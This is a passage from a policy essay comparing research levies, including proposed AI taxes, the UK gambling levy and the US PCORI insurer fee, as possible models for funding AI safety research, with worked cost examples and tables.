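The proposal is more like a research levy than most of the American ones, since it charges a fixed percentage of revenue for a purpose connected to the industry. Mistral would also have to pay it, though probably less than its larger American rivals. If a developer can support a 1% levy for culture, a 0.1% levy for safety research would not be an excessive burden.

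Other European politicians have been less specific. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he wasn't sure how to do it.

### What critics and companies have said

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that a special tax on AI would harm innovation and that customers would end up paying it. He would prefer countries with a value-added tax to extend it to digital services it doesn't yet cover. Holtz-Eakin doesn't expect AI to replace workers too quickly for governments to cope. He points out that governments could still tax income and consumption in an economy with more AI.

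These arguments are stronger against a large tax meant to replace lost payroll revenue than against a small research levy. If a developer passed the full charge on to customers, a 3% tax would add about 60 cents to a $20 subscription, and a 0.1% levy would add about 2 cents. The argument about existing taxes is also weaker against a levy, because legislators might want to charge the companies that create a risk even if the government could raise the money elsewhere.

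Some AI executives have been willing to pay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the federal government could take 3% of the revenue from using AI models and redistribute it, though he acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders in June 2026 and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. In April, OpenAI had suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly new taxes related to automated labour.

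The Sanders bill cites earlier proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic for public wealth funds as evidence that industry leaders support the approach, but in the passages it quotes, neither company proposed giving the government half its shares. Neither company responded when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the proposed taxes or public ownership.

The executives were also talking mainly about sharing AI's economic benefits. Amodei's 3% would cost our example developer up to $1.5 billion a year, over twice what PCORI awarded in fiscal 2024, but he wasn't proposing to spend it on research. A company might be willing to pay for benefits for displaced workers but oppose a much smaller payment to researchers who could show that its latest model was dangerous.

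### Reserving money for safety research

None of the bills described above reserves money for AI safety research. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, would, through a tax on data. Like a token tax, it would require the government to define and count something that developers can divide up in many ways. Faivre and Cen's AI tax was meant to fund oversight, and Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be voluntary.

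Congress has instead considered funding AI safety work from general taxation. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Developers would contribute only through the taxes they already pay. Raising the same amount from our example developer alone would require a levy of 0.2% of its revenue.

New York could create a research levy more quickly by amending section 1428, because the state will already have a list of the companies that must pay and a department that collects the money. If legislators added $50 million a year for independent research to the $10.4 million for administration, and five developers shared the total equally, each would pay about $12 million a year.

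That is 0.024% of our example developer's revenue, but 2.4% of the revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Equal shares might be tolerable for a small administrative charge but would be unfair for a large research budget. New York would also have to keep its law in force, and the White House opposes separate state rules on AI.

None of the federal bills appears to have become law by December 2026. Any that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

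The table sorts the charges by what the money is for. The costs are for our example developer and are yearly unless marked otherwise.

| Purpose | Charge | Base and rate | Cost to example developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | RAISE Act assessment | Share of administrative costs, formula unclear | About $2.1 million with five equal payers | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
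| Workers | Casar, Foushee and Jacobs tax | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher; rises with unemployment | At least $1.5 billion | House bill |
| Workers | Wyden tax | New excise tax and changes for data centres | Unclear | Proposal |
| Workers | Warren tax | Partly data centres' energy use | Unclear | Proposal |
| Workers | Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Not set | Unclear | Proposal |
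| Public wealth | Sanders tax | New shares until the government owns 50% | Shares worth $500 billion, initially | Senate bill |
| Public wealth | Steyer tax | A fraction of a cent per token | Unclear | Campaign proposal |
| Public wealth | Amodei's suggestion | 3% of revenue from model use | Up to $1.5 billion | Suggestion |
| Culture | Mensch levy | 1% to 1.5% of European revenue | $100 million to $150 million | Proposal |
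| Safety research | Effective Altruism Forum tax | Data | Unclear | Online proposal |

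## Setting the rates and dividing the money in the UK gambling levy

British gambling companies first had to pay a research levy in 2025, although ministers had been able to impose one for almost twenty years. Under section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005, ministers needed only regulations approved by Parliament to charge every company with an operating licence, but they relied on donations instead.

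The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required operators to donate each year as a condition of their licence. It had no power to set the amount, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), so an operator could presumably comply by giving very little. The main recipient was GambleAware, a charity that funded research, education and treatment.

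Ministers probably saw less need for a levy as the donations grew. The LabourList opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) puts funding for research, education and treatment at about £6 million a year in 2013. In 2022/23, GambleAware alone received about £47 million. The article also accuses bookmakers of using donations to resist reform by paying for work that made existing protections look effective. This may help explain the delay, but it is one critic's interpretation.

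Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* reports that the industry gave GambleAware 0.1% of profits, while the largest operators gave 1% of their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings). Four companies provided the vast majority of the money, and many of their rivals were free-riding. Operators could also choose which organisations to support, so people suspected them of influencing the research.

### What the consultation changed

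In April 2023 the government announced that it would use its power at last, and it consulted on the details from October to December. It received only 163 responses, mostly from organisations with a stake in the outcome, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion. Among public health and treatment providers, 60% supported the proposed way of charging the levy, compared with only 24% of industry respondents.

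The original plan put the four largest operators in a special category that would have kept paying 1% while other operators moved up to their full rates over three years. The four objected that this would penalise them for having given more than their rivals, and a merger or sale could have changed which companies the rule covered. The government dropped both the special category and the three-year transition. All companies with the same type of licence now pay the same rate.

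The government also abandoned a plan to exempt companies with a yield below £500,000, after finding that this would exempt about 80% of licence holders and that lowering the threshold to £100,000 would make little difference. It decided to waive only bills of £10 or less, which for an online operator means a yield of up to about £909. No company below the original threshold would owe more than £5,500, so the main benefit of including small companies is that the rest of the industry can't accuse them of free-riding.

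Finally, the government raised the rates slightly. The Commission had calculated that the original ones would bring in about £84 million a year, and ministers wanted £90 million to £100 million.

### Working out a company's bill

The table gives the main rates.

| Type of licence | Rate | Levy on a yield of £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% | £110,000 |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £50,000 |
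| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% | £20,000 |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% | £10,000 |

If an online casino's customers in Great Britain stake £1 billion in a year and win back £960 million, the casino's yield is £40 million. It owes 1.1% of that, or £440,000. Research gets £88,000, prevention £132,000 and treatment £220,000.

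A land-based casino takes £200 million in stakes and pays out £160 million. Its yield is also £40 million, but it owes only £200,000, of which £40,000 goes to research. The casino may need a second licence to install and maintain its gaming machines. Operators complained that the original plan would have charged them twice, with a higher rate for the machine licence than for the casino itself. The government responded by setting the rate for machine licences at 0.1%.

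The Commission calculates each bill from returns that operators already have to file. According to the UK government's guidance for operators, invoices go out on 1 September and cover the financial year that ended in March. Operators must pay in full before 1 October. The Commission can revoke the licence of a company that pays late, unless the company made an administrative error.

Charging operators on the previous year's yield avoids the need for forecasts. The government had considered using projected yield, but it would then have had to issue refunds or extra bills whenever the projections were wrong. The drawback is that a company whose business has just collapsed still has to pay a levy based on the previous year's higher yield.

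For the first bills, the Commission used only nine months of returns, from July 2024 to March 2025, and multiplied them by one and one-third. An operator with a yield of £30 million over those months paid as if it had earned £40 million in a year. An operator that usually made most of its money in spring paid less than it would have on a full year's returns, because the nine months left out April to June.

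### Why online operators pay more

The government said it was charging online operators more because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling than some land-based ones, and because land-based companies have higher operating costs.

The second reason matters because the levy applies to yield rather than profit. Suppose our online casino has costs of £32 million and a profit of £8 million, while our land-based casino has costs of £37 million and a profit of £3 million. The levy takes 5.5% of the online casino's profit and 6.7% of the land-based casino's. If both paid the online rate, the land-based casino would lose almost 15% of its profit.

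Public health groups disagreed with the lower rates for land-based gambling, pointing out that plenty of harmful gambling takes place in shops and casinos. They wanted a "polluter pays" levy, in which operators pay according to the harm they cause. The government replied that harmful gambling was too complex for a levy based purely on that principle.

The rates are a crude measure of harm. A company that offers bingo online pays five and a half times the rate of a bingo hall, whether or not its customers come to more harm. New Zealand sets its rates more carefully, using a formula that takes account of how many people seek help for problems with each of four kinds of gambling. A sector can expect to pay more if more people seek help because of it. This approach requires good data, which the UK government said it didn't have.

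Section 123 doesn't let British ministers exempt a whole class of licence holders, so even charity lotteries must pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery doesn't pay the levy because it operates under a separate law.

### Setting a target and exceeding it

The government arrived at £90 million to £100 million by looking at what similar work cost in other areas of health. It admitted that the evidence was too poor to add up the cost of the research and services that Britain needed. This range was about twice what the voluntary system had been raising.

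The levy raised almost £120 million in its first year, well above this target, although Murray (2025) described the figure as "subject to final checks" in a ministerial statement to Parliament. In *Gambling*, a written answer a week later, Murray (2025) attributed about 83% of the money to remote licence holders, which are mainly online companies. They therefore paid almost £100 million, and casinos, betting shops and the rest paid about £20 million.

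The levy now depends heavily on the growth of online casinos. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reports that online casinos' yield rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026, while the yield from online betting fell by 6.6%. At a rate of 1.1%, online casinos would owe about £63 million in the levy's second year, roughly £8 million more than the same rate would raise from the previous year's yield.

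Finance ministries dislike budgets that grow automatically like this, but if harm rises with gamblers' losses, there may be more to study and more people to treat. A greater difficulty is that if prevention persuaded people to gamble less, the levy would raise less money for prevention.

### Dividing the money

The government had consulted on ranges of 10–20% for research, 15–30% for prevention and 40–60% for treatment. It chose the top of the ranges for research and prevention and the middle for treatment. Of the announced total, prevention gets almost £36 million and treatment almost £60 million.

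The regulations that created the levy don't specify how the money is divided, so ministers could apparently change the split without Parliament amending them. Ministers have promised to review the split by 2030. A researcher planning a ten-year study can therefore rely on the law to keep gambling companies paying, but research's 20% share could change during the study.

NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments are in charge of treatment. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, is responsible for prevention in England. The UK government adopted the Barnett formula, which is based largely on population, to divide the treatment money between the three nations. The Scottish Government's *Tackling gambling harms, supporting mental health* gives Scotland's share of the levy as £7.9 million.

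The reported research budget is less than a fifth of £120 million. The University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* (2026) puts it at £22.1 million for 2025–26, including funding for the Gambling Commission's own research. That is exactly 20% of £110.5 million, so the government seems to have divided about £9.5 million less than the full £120 million.

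Refunds may explain the difference. In September 2025 the Commission charged operators for some revenue from customers abroad. It later decided that the levy covered only gambling by people physically in Great Britain, cancelled those invoices and promised refunds by the end of February 2026. Refunds of £9.5 million would account for the whole gap, but the government doesn't appear to have published the amount refunded. Ministers were still using the £120 million figure in March, after the refunds were due.

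### Where the research money goes

Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI expects to spend about £20 million to £25 million a year on gambling research from 2025 to 2030 and may extend the programme after that. Its Arts and Humanities Research Council leads the work.

Only part of this spending is new. GambleAware spent about £9 million on research in 2022/23. If it would have continued at that rate, the levy has added about £13 million a year, so about 60% of the levy's research spending is additional. This estimate leaves out the money that researchers used to get from regulatory settlements, which are payments that companies make after breaking the rules. PressGiochi's *UK, Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission decided in July 2026 to send these payments to the government's general account, partly to avoid duplicating work that the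 levy funds.

UKRI may also struggle to find enough good researchers. Its research councils had awarded only about £3 million for gambling research since 2019, and the government did not think a shortage of funds was the main reason. Gambling had low status as an academic subject, so a few people produced most of the British studies. The levy gives others a reason to enter the field, but they will need time to become experts.

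UKRI began with small projects. It paid for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, offering up to £50,000 for each, and for 19 partnerships between universities and organisations such as charities and public services. Four researchers also received fellowships to work on policy. One is studying gambling advertising for the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is responsible for both the levy and gambling policy.

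The largest project is the Gambling Harms Research UK Evidence Centre, which opened in May 2026 with an initial budget of about £10 million. Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow leads it, with partners at Sheffield, Swansea and King's College London. The centre does its own research, trains new researchers and coordinates the 19 partnerships. By August, UKRI was also inviting applications for research grants on gambling harm and on the links between gambling and video games.

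### The dispute over industry partners

UKRI's call for proposals to run the centre caused an argument almost immediately. It required applicants to partner with organisations outside universities and listed "industry" as a possible partner. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that UKRI revised the call seven times in under two months to clarify its position.

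Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, thought that the research themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". He worried that researchers would focus on what was wrong with individual gamblers, such as existing illnesses, and neglect advertising and addictive products.

UKRI replied that applicants did not have to work with gambling companies. It would allow such work only for a limited time and a specific purpose, and only if the research could not succeed without it. It also said that "industry" in the call meant commercial enterprises of any kind. Prochaska welcomed this but thought that organisations funded by gambling companies could still get involved.

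The projects UKRI has funded partly address the worry about themes. They include reviews of relapse, sleep and menstrual changes, but also of marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship and how companies contribute to gambling harm. UKRI clearly hasn't confined researchers to the psychology of gamblers, though we can't tell from the titles whether the researchers will reach conclusions that the industry dislikes.

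A complete ban on contact with gambling companies would make it harder for researchers to get the companies' detailed records of how people gamble. The government wanted UKRI to encourage companies to share this data. A researcher who depends on a company's goodwill for data may hesitate to criticise the company, even if it pays nothing towards the study. Requiring companies to hand over data through the regulator would be safer than leaving each researcher to negotiate.

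Some academics wanted to go further and impose a bar of at least three years on anyone who had taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, suggested that five years was good practice. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that this would exclude almost every established gambling researcher in the country. UKRI decided to rely on peer review and checks for conflicts of interest.

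A temporary ban makes sense in a large field, where a funder can choose other good researchers, but in a small one it may leave the most important studies to inexperienced people. The government could have avoided some of this problem by introducing the levy ten years earlier, before so many researchers had taken the industry's money.

### What the levy costs the industry

Operators' objections during the consultation were mainly about fairness. They included the complaints about double charging and the four largest companies, and land-based businesses also said they were already under financial pressure. When the government confirmed the levy, the head of the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, was concerned about the tone of the announcement, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*.

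Some of the largest donors may have ended up paying less. For example, a company with a yield of £600 million online and £400 million in betting shops would have given £10 million a year if it donated 1% of its total yield. Under the levy it would owe £6.6 million for the online business and £2 million for the shops, a total of £8.6 million. An online rival with a yield of £100 million that had been giving 0.1% would go from paying £100,000 to paying £1.1 million.

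Ordinary gambling taxes cost far more than the levy. LBC's *Gambling firms backlash after Chancellor hits them with tax rise* (2026) reports that Remote Gaming Duty, the tax on online casino games, rose from 21% to 40% in April 2026. If our online casino paid the duty on its whole £40 million yield, its tax would rise by £7.6 million, about 17 times its levy bill. Duty on online betting is due to rise from 15% to 25% in April 2027, and the November 2026 Budget increased the tax on higher-stakes gaming machines from 20% to 25%.

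The Betting and Gaming Council warned that the machine tax could destroy almost 9,000 jobs and make illegal gambling more attractive. These warnings would be much less convincing against a levy of 0.5%. But companies pay the levy in addition to other charges, including the regulator's licence fees. The government planned to raise those fees by 25% overall in October 2026, according to PressGiochi's *Regno Unito, il DCMS pubblica gli esiti della consultazione* (2026).

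### The effect on existing services

Replacing GambleAware was harder than collecting the levy. Charities had been providing about 90% of gambling support and treatment in England, mostly through a network that GambleAware funded. They had to keep helping people while the government replaced their main source of income with new ones.

Operators paid their first levy bills by October 2025, but the new bodies were not due to take over until April 2026. In late March, SBC News (2026) reported that there was still no confirmation of how the money would be spent in England. Without that confirmation, a charity can't easily promise its counsellors another year's work. GamCare, the largest provider, built up a £16 million reserve to protect its services, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026), but smaller charities are unlikely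 to have been able to do the same.

The choice of charities was also controversial. The LabourList article said OHID had refused prevention grants to some independent charities on vague grounds, while approving older ones that had built up healthy reserves from industry donations. If so, cutting the link with gambling companies may have favoured the charities that had benefited most from that link. The article gives only the critics' side, and OHID may have had good reasons for its decisions.

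OHID's plans included £25.4 million in grants for charities and community groups and £12 million for local authorities, according to The Stratford Observer's *UK to allocate £25.4m to tackle gambling-related harm*. On 6 November 2026, seven months after the new system began, OHID added seven organisations to its list of grant recipients. That made 40 recipients in total, according to Tupikova's *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (2026).

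### Who checks the spending

Gambling companies have no seats on the Levy Programme Board, which oversees the whole system. Its members come from DCMS, the Treasury, the health and science departments, and the Scottish and Welsh governments. This limits the industry's influence but gives ministers a lot. LabourList argues that DCMS cares more about gambling companies doing well than about their customers' health.

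The government planned an advisory group that would include researchers, charities and people who had experienced gambling harm. By December 2025 it had renamed this the Delivery Group and described it as a meeting of officials and the bodies that spend the money. The government still promised to listen to people who had experienced gambling harm but had not decided how.

DCMS has also promised an annual report on the levy's finances and progress. Murray (2026), in *Gambling*, told Parliament in March that he expected the first that summer. It did not appear to be public by early December. Until DCMS publishes it, outsiders can't check how much the Commission refunded, how UKRI and the Commission divided the £22.1 million, or how much of the first year's money has reached researchers.

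## Building an independent research institute on an insurer fee

The US insurer fee mainly funds the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which is outside the government, whereas officials oversee the British gambling levy. When Congress authorised PCORI, it promised ten years of income and reserved board seats for insurers and for the manufacturers whose products the institute would study.

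### Trials that few companies will pay for

A drug company will pay for a trial to show that its new drug works, because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It has much less reason to test the drug against a rival's, which might turn out to be better. When many companies sell an old drug cheaply, perhaps nobody has a good reason to pay for a trial. According to GAO's 2025 review, PCORI awarded $18.2 million for a trial comparing low and high doses of aspirin in people with heart disease, and an aspirin manufacturer could hardly have earned that back from the results.

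Insurers have more to gain, but they can free-ride. Suppose an $18 million trial shows that a cheap treatment works as well as an expensive one, saving American insurers $60 million in total. If an insurer with a tenth of the market funded the trial alone, it would spend $18 million to save $6 million, while its competitors would save $54 million without paying anything.

A few organisations compared treatments before 2010, mostly by reviewing trials that others had run. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials mentions the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which had reviewed evidence since 1985, and a university project in Oregon that advised large insurers and state Medicaid agencies on drugs. Reviews are cheap (PCORI later paid $267,750 for one on urinary incontinence), but they are of little use if nobody has run a good trial.

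According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparative Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness Research*, supporters of public funding argued that rising health spending made information on how treatments compare more necessary. Congress put $1.1 billion into this research in 2009 as part of its economic stimulus, according to the agency's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029* (2020). The insurer fee, created a year later by the Affordable Care Act, was meant to last longer.

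### Following the money

The rate of $3.84 per person was up from $3.47 the year before, according to the law firm Groom. An employer with 1,000 people on its plan would pay $370 more. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts the rate each year, so Congress doesn't need to vote on increases. The IRS also collects the money, so PCORI doesn't need a billing department.

The Treasury passes the net revenue to the trust fund and adds a contribution from general taxation. The U.S. Code's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund* fixes this contribution in advance, at $10 million for fiscal 2010, $50 million for 2011 and $150 million a year from 2012 to 2019. Fee revenue started to reach the fund in fiscal 2013.

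The fund had three sources of money in its first decade, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) explains. Besides the fee and the Treasury's contribution, it received transfers from Medicare, the public health programme for older and disabled people. These began at $1 per beneficiary in fiscal 2013. Congress relied on larger Treasury contributions when it extended the fund in 2019:

| Fiscal year | Treasury contribution |
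|---|---|
| 2020 | $275.5 million |
| 2021 | $285 million |
| 2022 | $293.5 million |
| 2023 | $311.5 million |
| 2024 | $320 million |
| 2025 | $338 million |
| 2026 | $355.5 million |
| 2027 | $363.5 million |
| 2028 | $381 million |
| 2029 | $399 million |

Fee revenue is harder to predict because it depends on how many people have insurance. OpenOMB's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, which reproduces the White House budget office's approval for spending from the fund, gives a forecast for what appears to be fiscal 2023:

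| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected fee revenue | $390.0 million |
| Treasury contribution | $311.5 million |
| Expected interest | $1.3 million |
| Automatic budget cuts | –$40.0 million |
| Money held back by earlier cuts | $37.5 million |
| Balance from the previous year | $0.3 million |
| **Total available** | **$700.6 million** |
| To PCORI | $560.4 million |
| To the health department | $140.2 million |

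Insurers and employers therefore provided about 56% of the new money and taxpayers about 44%. The automatic cuts are less severe than they look, because the money can return to the fund. An earlier OpenOMB document, apparently for fiscal 2022, shows expected fee revenue of $367 million and cuts of about $37.7 million, and almost exactly that amount came back a year later.

PCORI gets about 80% of the fund and the Department of Health and Human Services gets 20%. The department must give four-fifths of its share to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which spreads research findings among doctors and trains researchers. The department uses the rest to improve the health data that researchers rely on. If we ignore the tax adjustment and the automatic cuts, an employer's $3,840 provides about $3,070 for PCORI, $610 for AHRQ and $150 for data.

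PCORI can spend its share without yearly approval from Congress, although the White House budget office still has to approve the release of the money. The statute also sets the split between PCORI and the department, which makes the split more secure than that of the British gambling levy.

Fixing the Treasury's contribution in statute makes it harder for a government to introduce a levy and then quietly cut its own research spending, because Congress would have to amend the law to reduce the contribution. Congress could still cut similar research elsewhere, for example at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

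The statute also protects the fund from being diverted to other uses. If anyone spends the fund's money on something the statute doesn't permit, no more money can go into it. A later Congress can't avoid this by approving the new use in an ordinary spending bill, because the approval counts only if it is in the trust fund chapter or a tax act.

### Who runs the institute

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, PCORI is neither an agency nor an establishment of the federal government. The president therefore can't appoint its director or fold it into a department. The directors of NIH and AHRQ sit on its board, or send someone in their place, but the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, appoints everyone else:

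| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Physicians and other providers, including a nurse and a hospital representative | 7 |
| Private payers, including at least one insurer and one self-insuring employer | 3 to 5 |
| Patients and consumers | 3 |
| Manufacturers of drugs, devices and diagnostic tests | 3 |
| Federal or state government | 2 |
| Quality improvement or independent health research | 1 |

Members serve at most two six-year terms. The terms are staggered, so a new Comptroller General can't replace the whole board at once. In 2026, for example, GAO's *Request for Nominations for the Board of Governors* invited nominations for a physician, a researcher and a representative of self-insuring employers. GAO also has to review PCORI's work, which is a little awkward because the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, selected PCORI's board.

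A full board has 23 members, so a decision needs 12 votes if everyone takes part. The payers have at most five, and would still need four more if all the manufacturers joined them. Payers, manufacturers and providers together would have 15, but these groups often want different things. An insurer would probably like a trial to favour the cheaper treatment, while a company selling a competing treatment and surgeons who perform an alternative operation would not.

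Board members must stay out of decisions in which they have a "real conflict of interest". This covers any direct financial benefit to the member or a close relative from a study's findings. It also covers benefits of more than $10,000 a year from companies that own or make the treatments under study, including the value of shares held. A member with $12,000 of shares in a heparin manufacturer would have to withdraw from decisions about the aspirin and heparin trial.

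The $10,000 rule fits manufacturers better than insurers. An insurance executive doesn't work for a company that makes heparin and may not benefit directly from a finding that saves the insurer money, so the executive might be free to vote on a study that matters a lot to the insurer.

PCORI also can't accept gifts or earn money from other activities, so a drug company can't pay it to run an extra trial of its product, and a large insurer can't gain influence by giving more than it owes. This is a clear improvement on the donations British gambling companies used to make.

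Outsiders can see a good deal of what PCORI does. The board has to meet in public except when it is discussing personnel, and PCORI has to publish conflicts of interest and hire a private firm to audit its accounts each year. The auditors found no material weaknesses in its financial controls in fiscal 2025, and GAO's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* (2026) identified no significant problems with the audit. A clean audit shows that PCORI's accounts are reliable, but it doesn't assess whether PCORI chose the right studies.

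### How a question becomes a study

The board first has to choose national priorities. It considers how common and serious a disease is, where the evidence is weak, how much treatment varies, what patients want, and how a treatment affects national spending. It then adopts a research agenda, weighing the cost of each type of research against how useful the results are likely to be. The public gets 45 to 60 days to comment on both, and the board can't delegate the final votes to staff.

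Expert panels help turn these broad aims into specific questions. They must include patients, practising clinicians and scientists. PCORI may also invite a technical expert from each manufacturer of a product under discussion. That could prevent mistakes about how a device works, but it gives companies another chance to influence a study's design.

Researchers then apply for funding. PCORI makes most of its awards to organisations such as universities and hospitals, although the law requires it to prefer NIH and AHRQ when those agencies' statutes allow them to do the work. Applicants have to explain how they will involve patients, doctors or other research partners and how hospitals could use the results. These partners may help decide what to measure. In a trial of blood thinners, for example, patients might care more about avoiding daily injections than a surgeon would expect.

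PCORI's studies take an average of five years from start to publication. For example, GAO reports that PCORI approved the trial comparing aspirin with heparin after a fracture in 2016, with an award of $11.2 million, and that the researchers finished their contract in 2023. By December 2024, PCORI had funded 950 studies, and researchers had completed 584 of them.

During a study, the researchers send PCORI a progress report every six months. At the end, scientists and patients review a draft of the final report. PCORI must release the findings, including the study's limitations, within 90 days. Researchers can publish their own articles if they sign an agreement about using the data.

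The health reform bill originally required researchers' articles to be entirely consistent with the findings produced under their PCORI contracts. If PCORI decided that an article wasn't, it would have had to refuse the researchers' institution new contracts for at least five years. This rule would have given universities a strong reason to discourage their staff from disagreeing with their funder, but a later section of the same act removed it.

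In practice, the 90-day limit applies to a short summary and starts when peer review ends. PCORI met it every time between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The full reports took a median of 12.3 months after peer review in fiscal 2024.

### What Congress forbade

PCORI can report that one treatment works better than another, but its findings must not include guidelines for doctors or recommendations about what insurers should cover or pay. An early version of the act said only that the findings were not mandates, and Congress tightened the restriction before the act passed.

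PCORI also can't judge treatments by a limit on cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less. Suppose a $400,000 treatment gives someone ten more years of life. If the person is in full health, the treatment costs $40,000 per QALY. If the person has a disability and analysts value each year at 0.6, the ten years count as only six QALYs and the cost rises to about $67,000 per QALY. A health system with a limit of $50,000 per QALY would pay for the treatment in the first case but not the second.

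*Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, the section of the U.S. Code that bans such limits, also covers Medicare. Officials can't use a QALY limit to decide what Medicare pays for, and they can't refuse coverage solely because of comparative research. They can consider PCORI's findings, but only through an open process with public comment. They also can't treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

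PCORI goes further than the ban on QALY limits and refuses to fund any study of cost-effectiveness, citing its legal restrictions. But since 2019 Congress has required its studies to consider economic effects where appropriate, such as patients' medical bills, time off work and future health costs. A PCORI study can therefore report that patients on one drug pay $2,000 more a year than patients on another, but not whether the more expensive drug's better results are worth the extra money.

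### Payers with seats but no veto

The design's main strength is that payers can give their opinion without threatening the budget. An insurer that dislikes a study can argue against it on the board, and might win. If it loses, it still owes $3.84 per person, whereas it could leave a voluntary fund.

It is still reasonable to object to giving industry any seats, because the conflict-of-interest rules work best for particular studies and the board's most important votes are about broad priorities. A manufacturer's representative could argue for more research on diabetes and less on back surgery without an obvious stake in any particular trial. It would be hard to tell whether the argument reflected medical need or the company's product range.

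Insurers and employers at least pay the fee. Manufacturers don't, yet they have three seats because PCORI studies their products. They know a lot about those products, and they may be more willing to accept an unwelcome result if they helped shape the agenda. But they could share that knowledge on an advisory panel without a vote. I would be even more cautious about giving votes to AI developers under a research levy, since they would both pay the levy and be the subject of the research.

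The aspirin trial is some evidence that PCORI will pay for research that threatens a more expensive product. But one trial can't show whether industry members have kept other questions off the agenda. To find out, an outsider would need to compare the topics the board rejected with those it approved.

The limits on cost research frustrate the organisations that pay the fee, but how much they matter depends on the result. If aspirin works as well as heparin, an insurer only has to compare prices to see which is better value. The decision is harder when a treatment works slightly better and costs far more, and PCORI can't fund the analysis that would most help an insurer decide whether to cover it.

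Congress may have had little choice. An institute that appeared to put a price on people's lives would have made many enemies, and patients' groups might have opposed the fee. Still, somebody has to decide how to spend limited money on health care. The restrictions leave insurers to do the calculation privately, so patients are less likely to see the assumptions behind it.

PCORI was also slow to produce results. In 2015 GAO expected it to receive about $3.5 billion by the end of fiscal 2019. By 2015 PCORI had chosen its priorities, adopted an agenda and started funding research, but it was still working out how to review the final reports, according to I Advance Senior Care's *PCORI doing its job, GAO says*. Researchers didn't complete the first PCORI-funded study until 2016, six years after the act passed.

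Some of this delay was unavoidable. PCORI received only $10 million in its first year and had to write scientific standards before it could fund trials properly. Large trials also take years. But the original funding lasted only until 2019, and building the institute took up much of that first decade. A legislature starting a similar body could save time by adopting an existing funder's peer-review procedures, or by paying for a few reviews and small studies in the first year.

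### Complaints from researchers

The researchers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 review were more concerned about paperwork than industry influence. Researchers from five of six studies called PCORI's reporting requirements burdensome. Peer review produced more comments than some of them expected, and addressing them took a long time. PCORI replied that it had shortened the process and offered regular training. Researchers from three of the studies also said the requirements had been useful, for example by making their reports easier to read. These complaints may not be typical, since GAO chose six studies out of hundreds.

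Researchers also had trouble recruiting patients. Some people refused to join because the treatment was expensive or their insurance didn't cover it, even though insurers were helping to fund the research through the fee. PCORI replied that it mostly studies established treatments, which insurance usually covers, and that paying patients' bills would leave less for research. In 2021 it nevertheless began a pilot to pay some of these costs, and has since awarded about $34.3 million across 44 studies.

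Several professional and patient organisations wanted PCORI to work with them more closely. Two suggested it fund studies to fill gaps that medical guideline developers had already found. PCORI said it was talking to these developers and encouraging applicants to look for such gaps. Organisations that GAO had interviewed earlier, for its 2018 review, were broadly positive. Most thought PCORI had changed how researchers work by involving patients, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools.

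### The share that went to the government

If Congress had put the whole programme inside the government, the money might have been spent slowly, as the health department's 20% has been. In fiscal 2023 the department had about $140 million available from the fund but committed only $66 million. It can keep unspent money for later years, and AHRQ was planning a programme worth up to $375 million to help doctors use research findings. By March 2025 AHRQ hadn't awarded any of that money.

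That month the department announced staff cuts and a plan to merge AHRQ into a new office. Key staff had already left, delaying an evaluation of AHRQ's work that GAO had been expecting since 2020. GAO recommended that the department complete the evaluation, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. PCORI gets its money from the same fund as AHRQ, but it isn't part of the government, so the department couldn't include it in the reorganisation.

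## Giving the payers a vote in agricultural research levies

American insurers have seats on PCORI's board, but they had no vote on whether to pay the fee. Farmers often do vote on their levies, and in some industries they also choose the rate.

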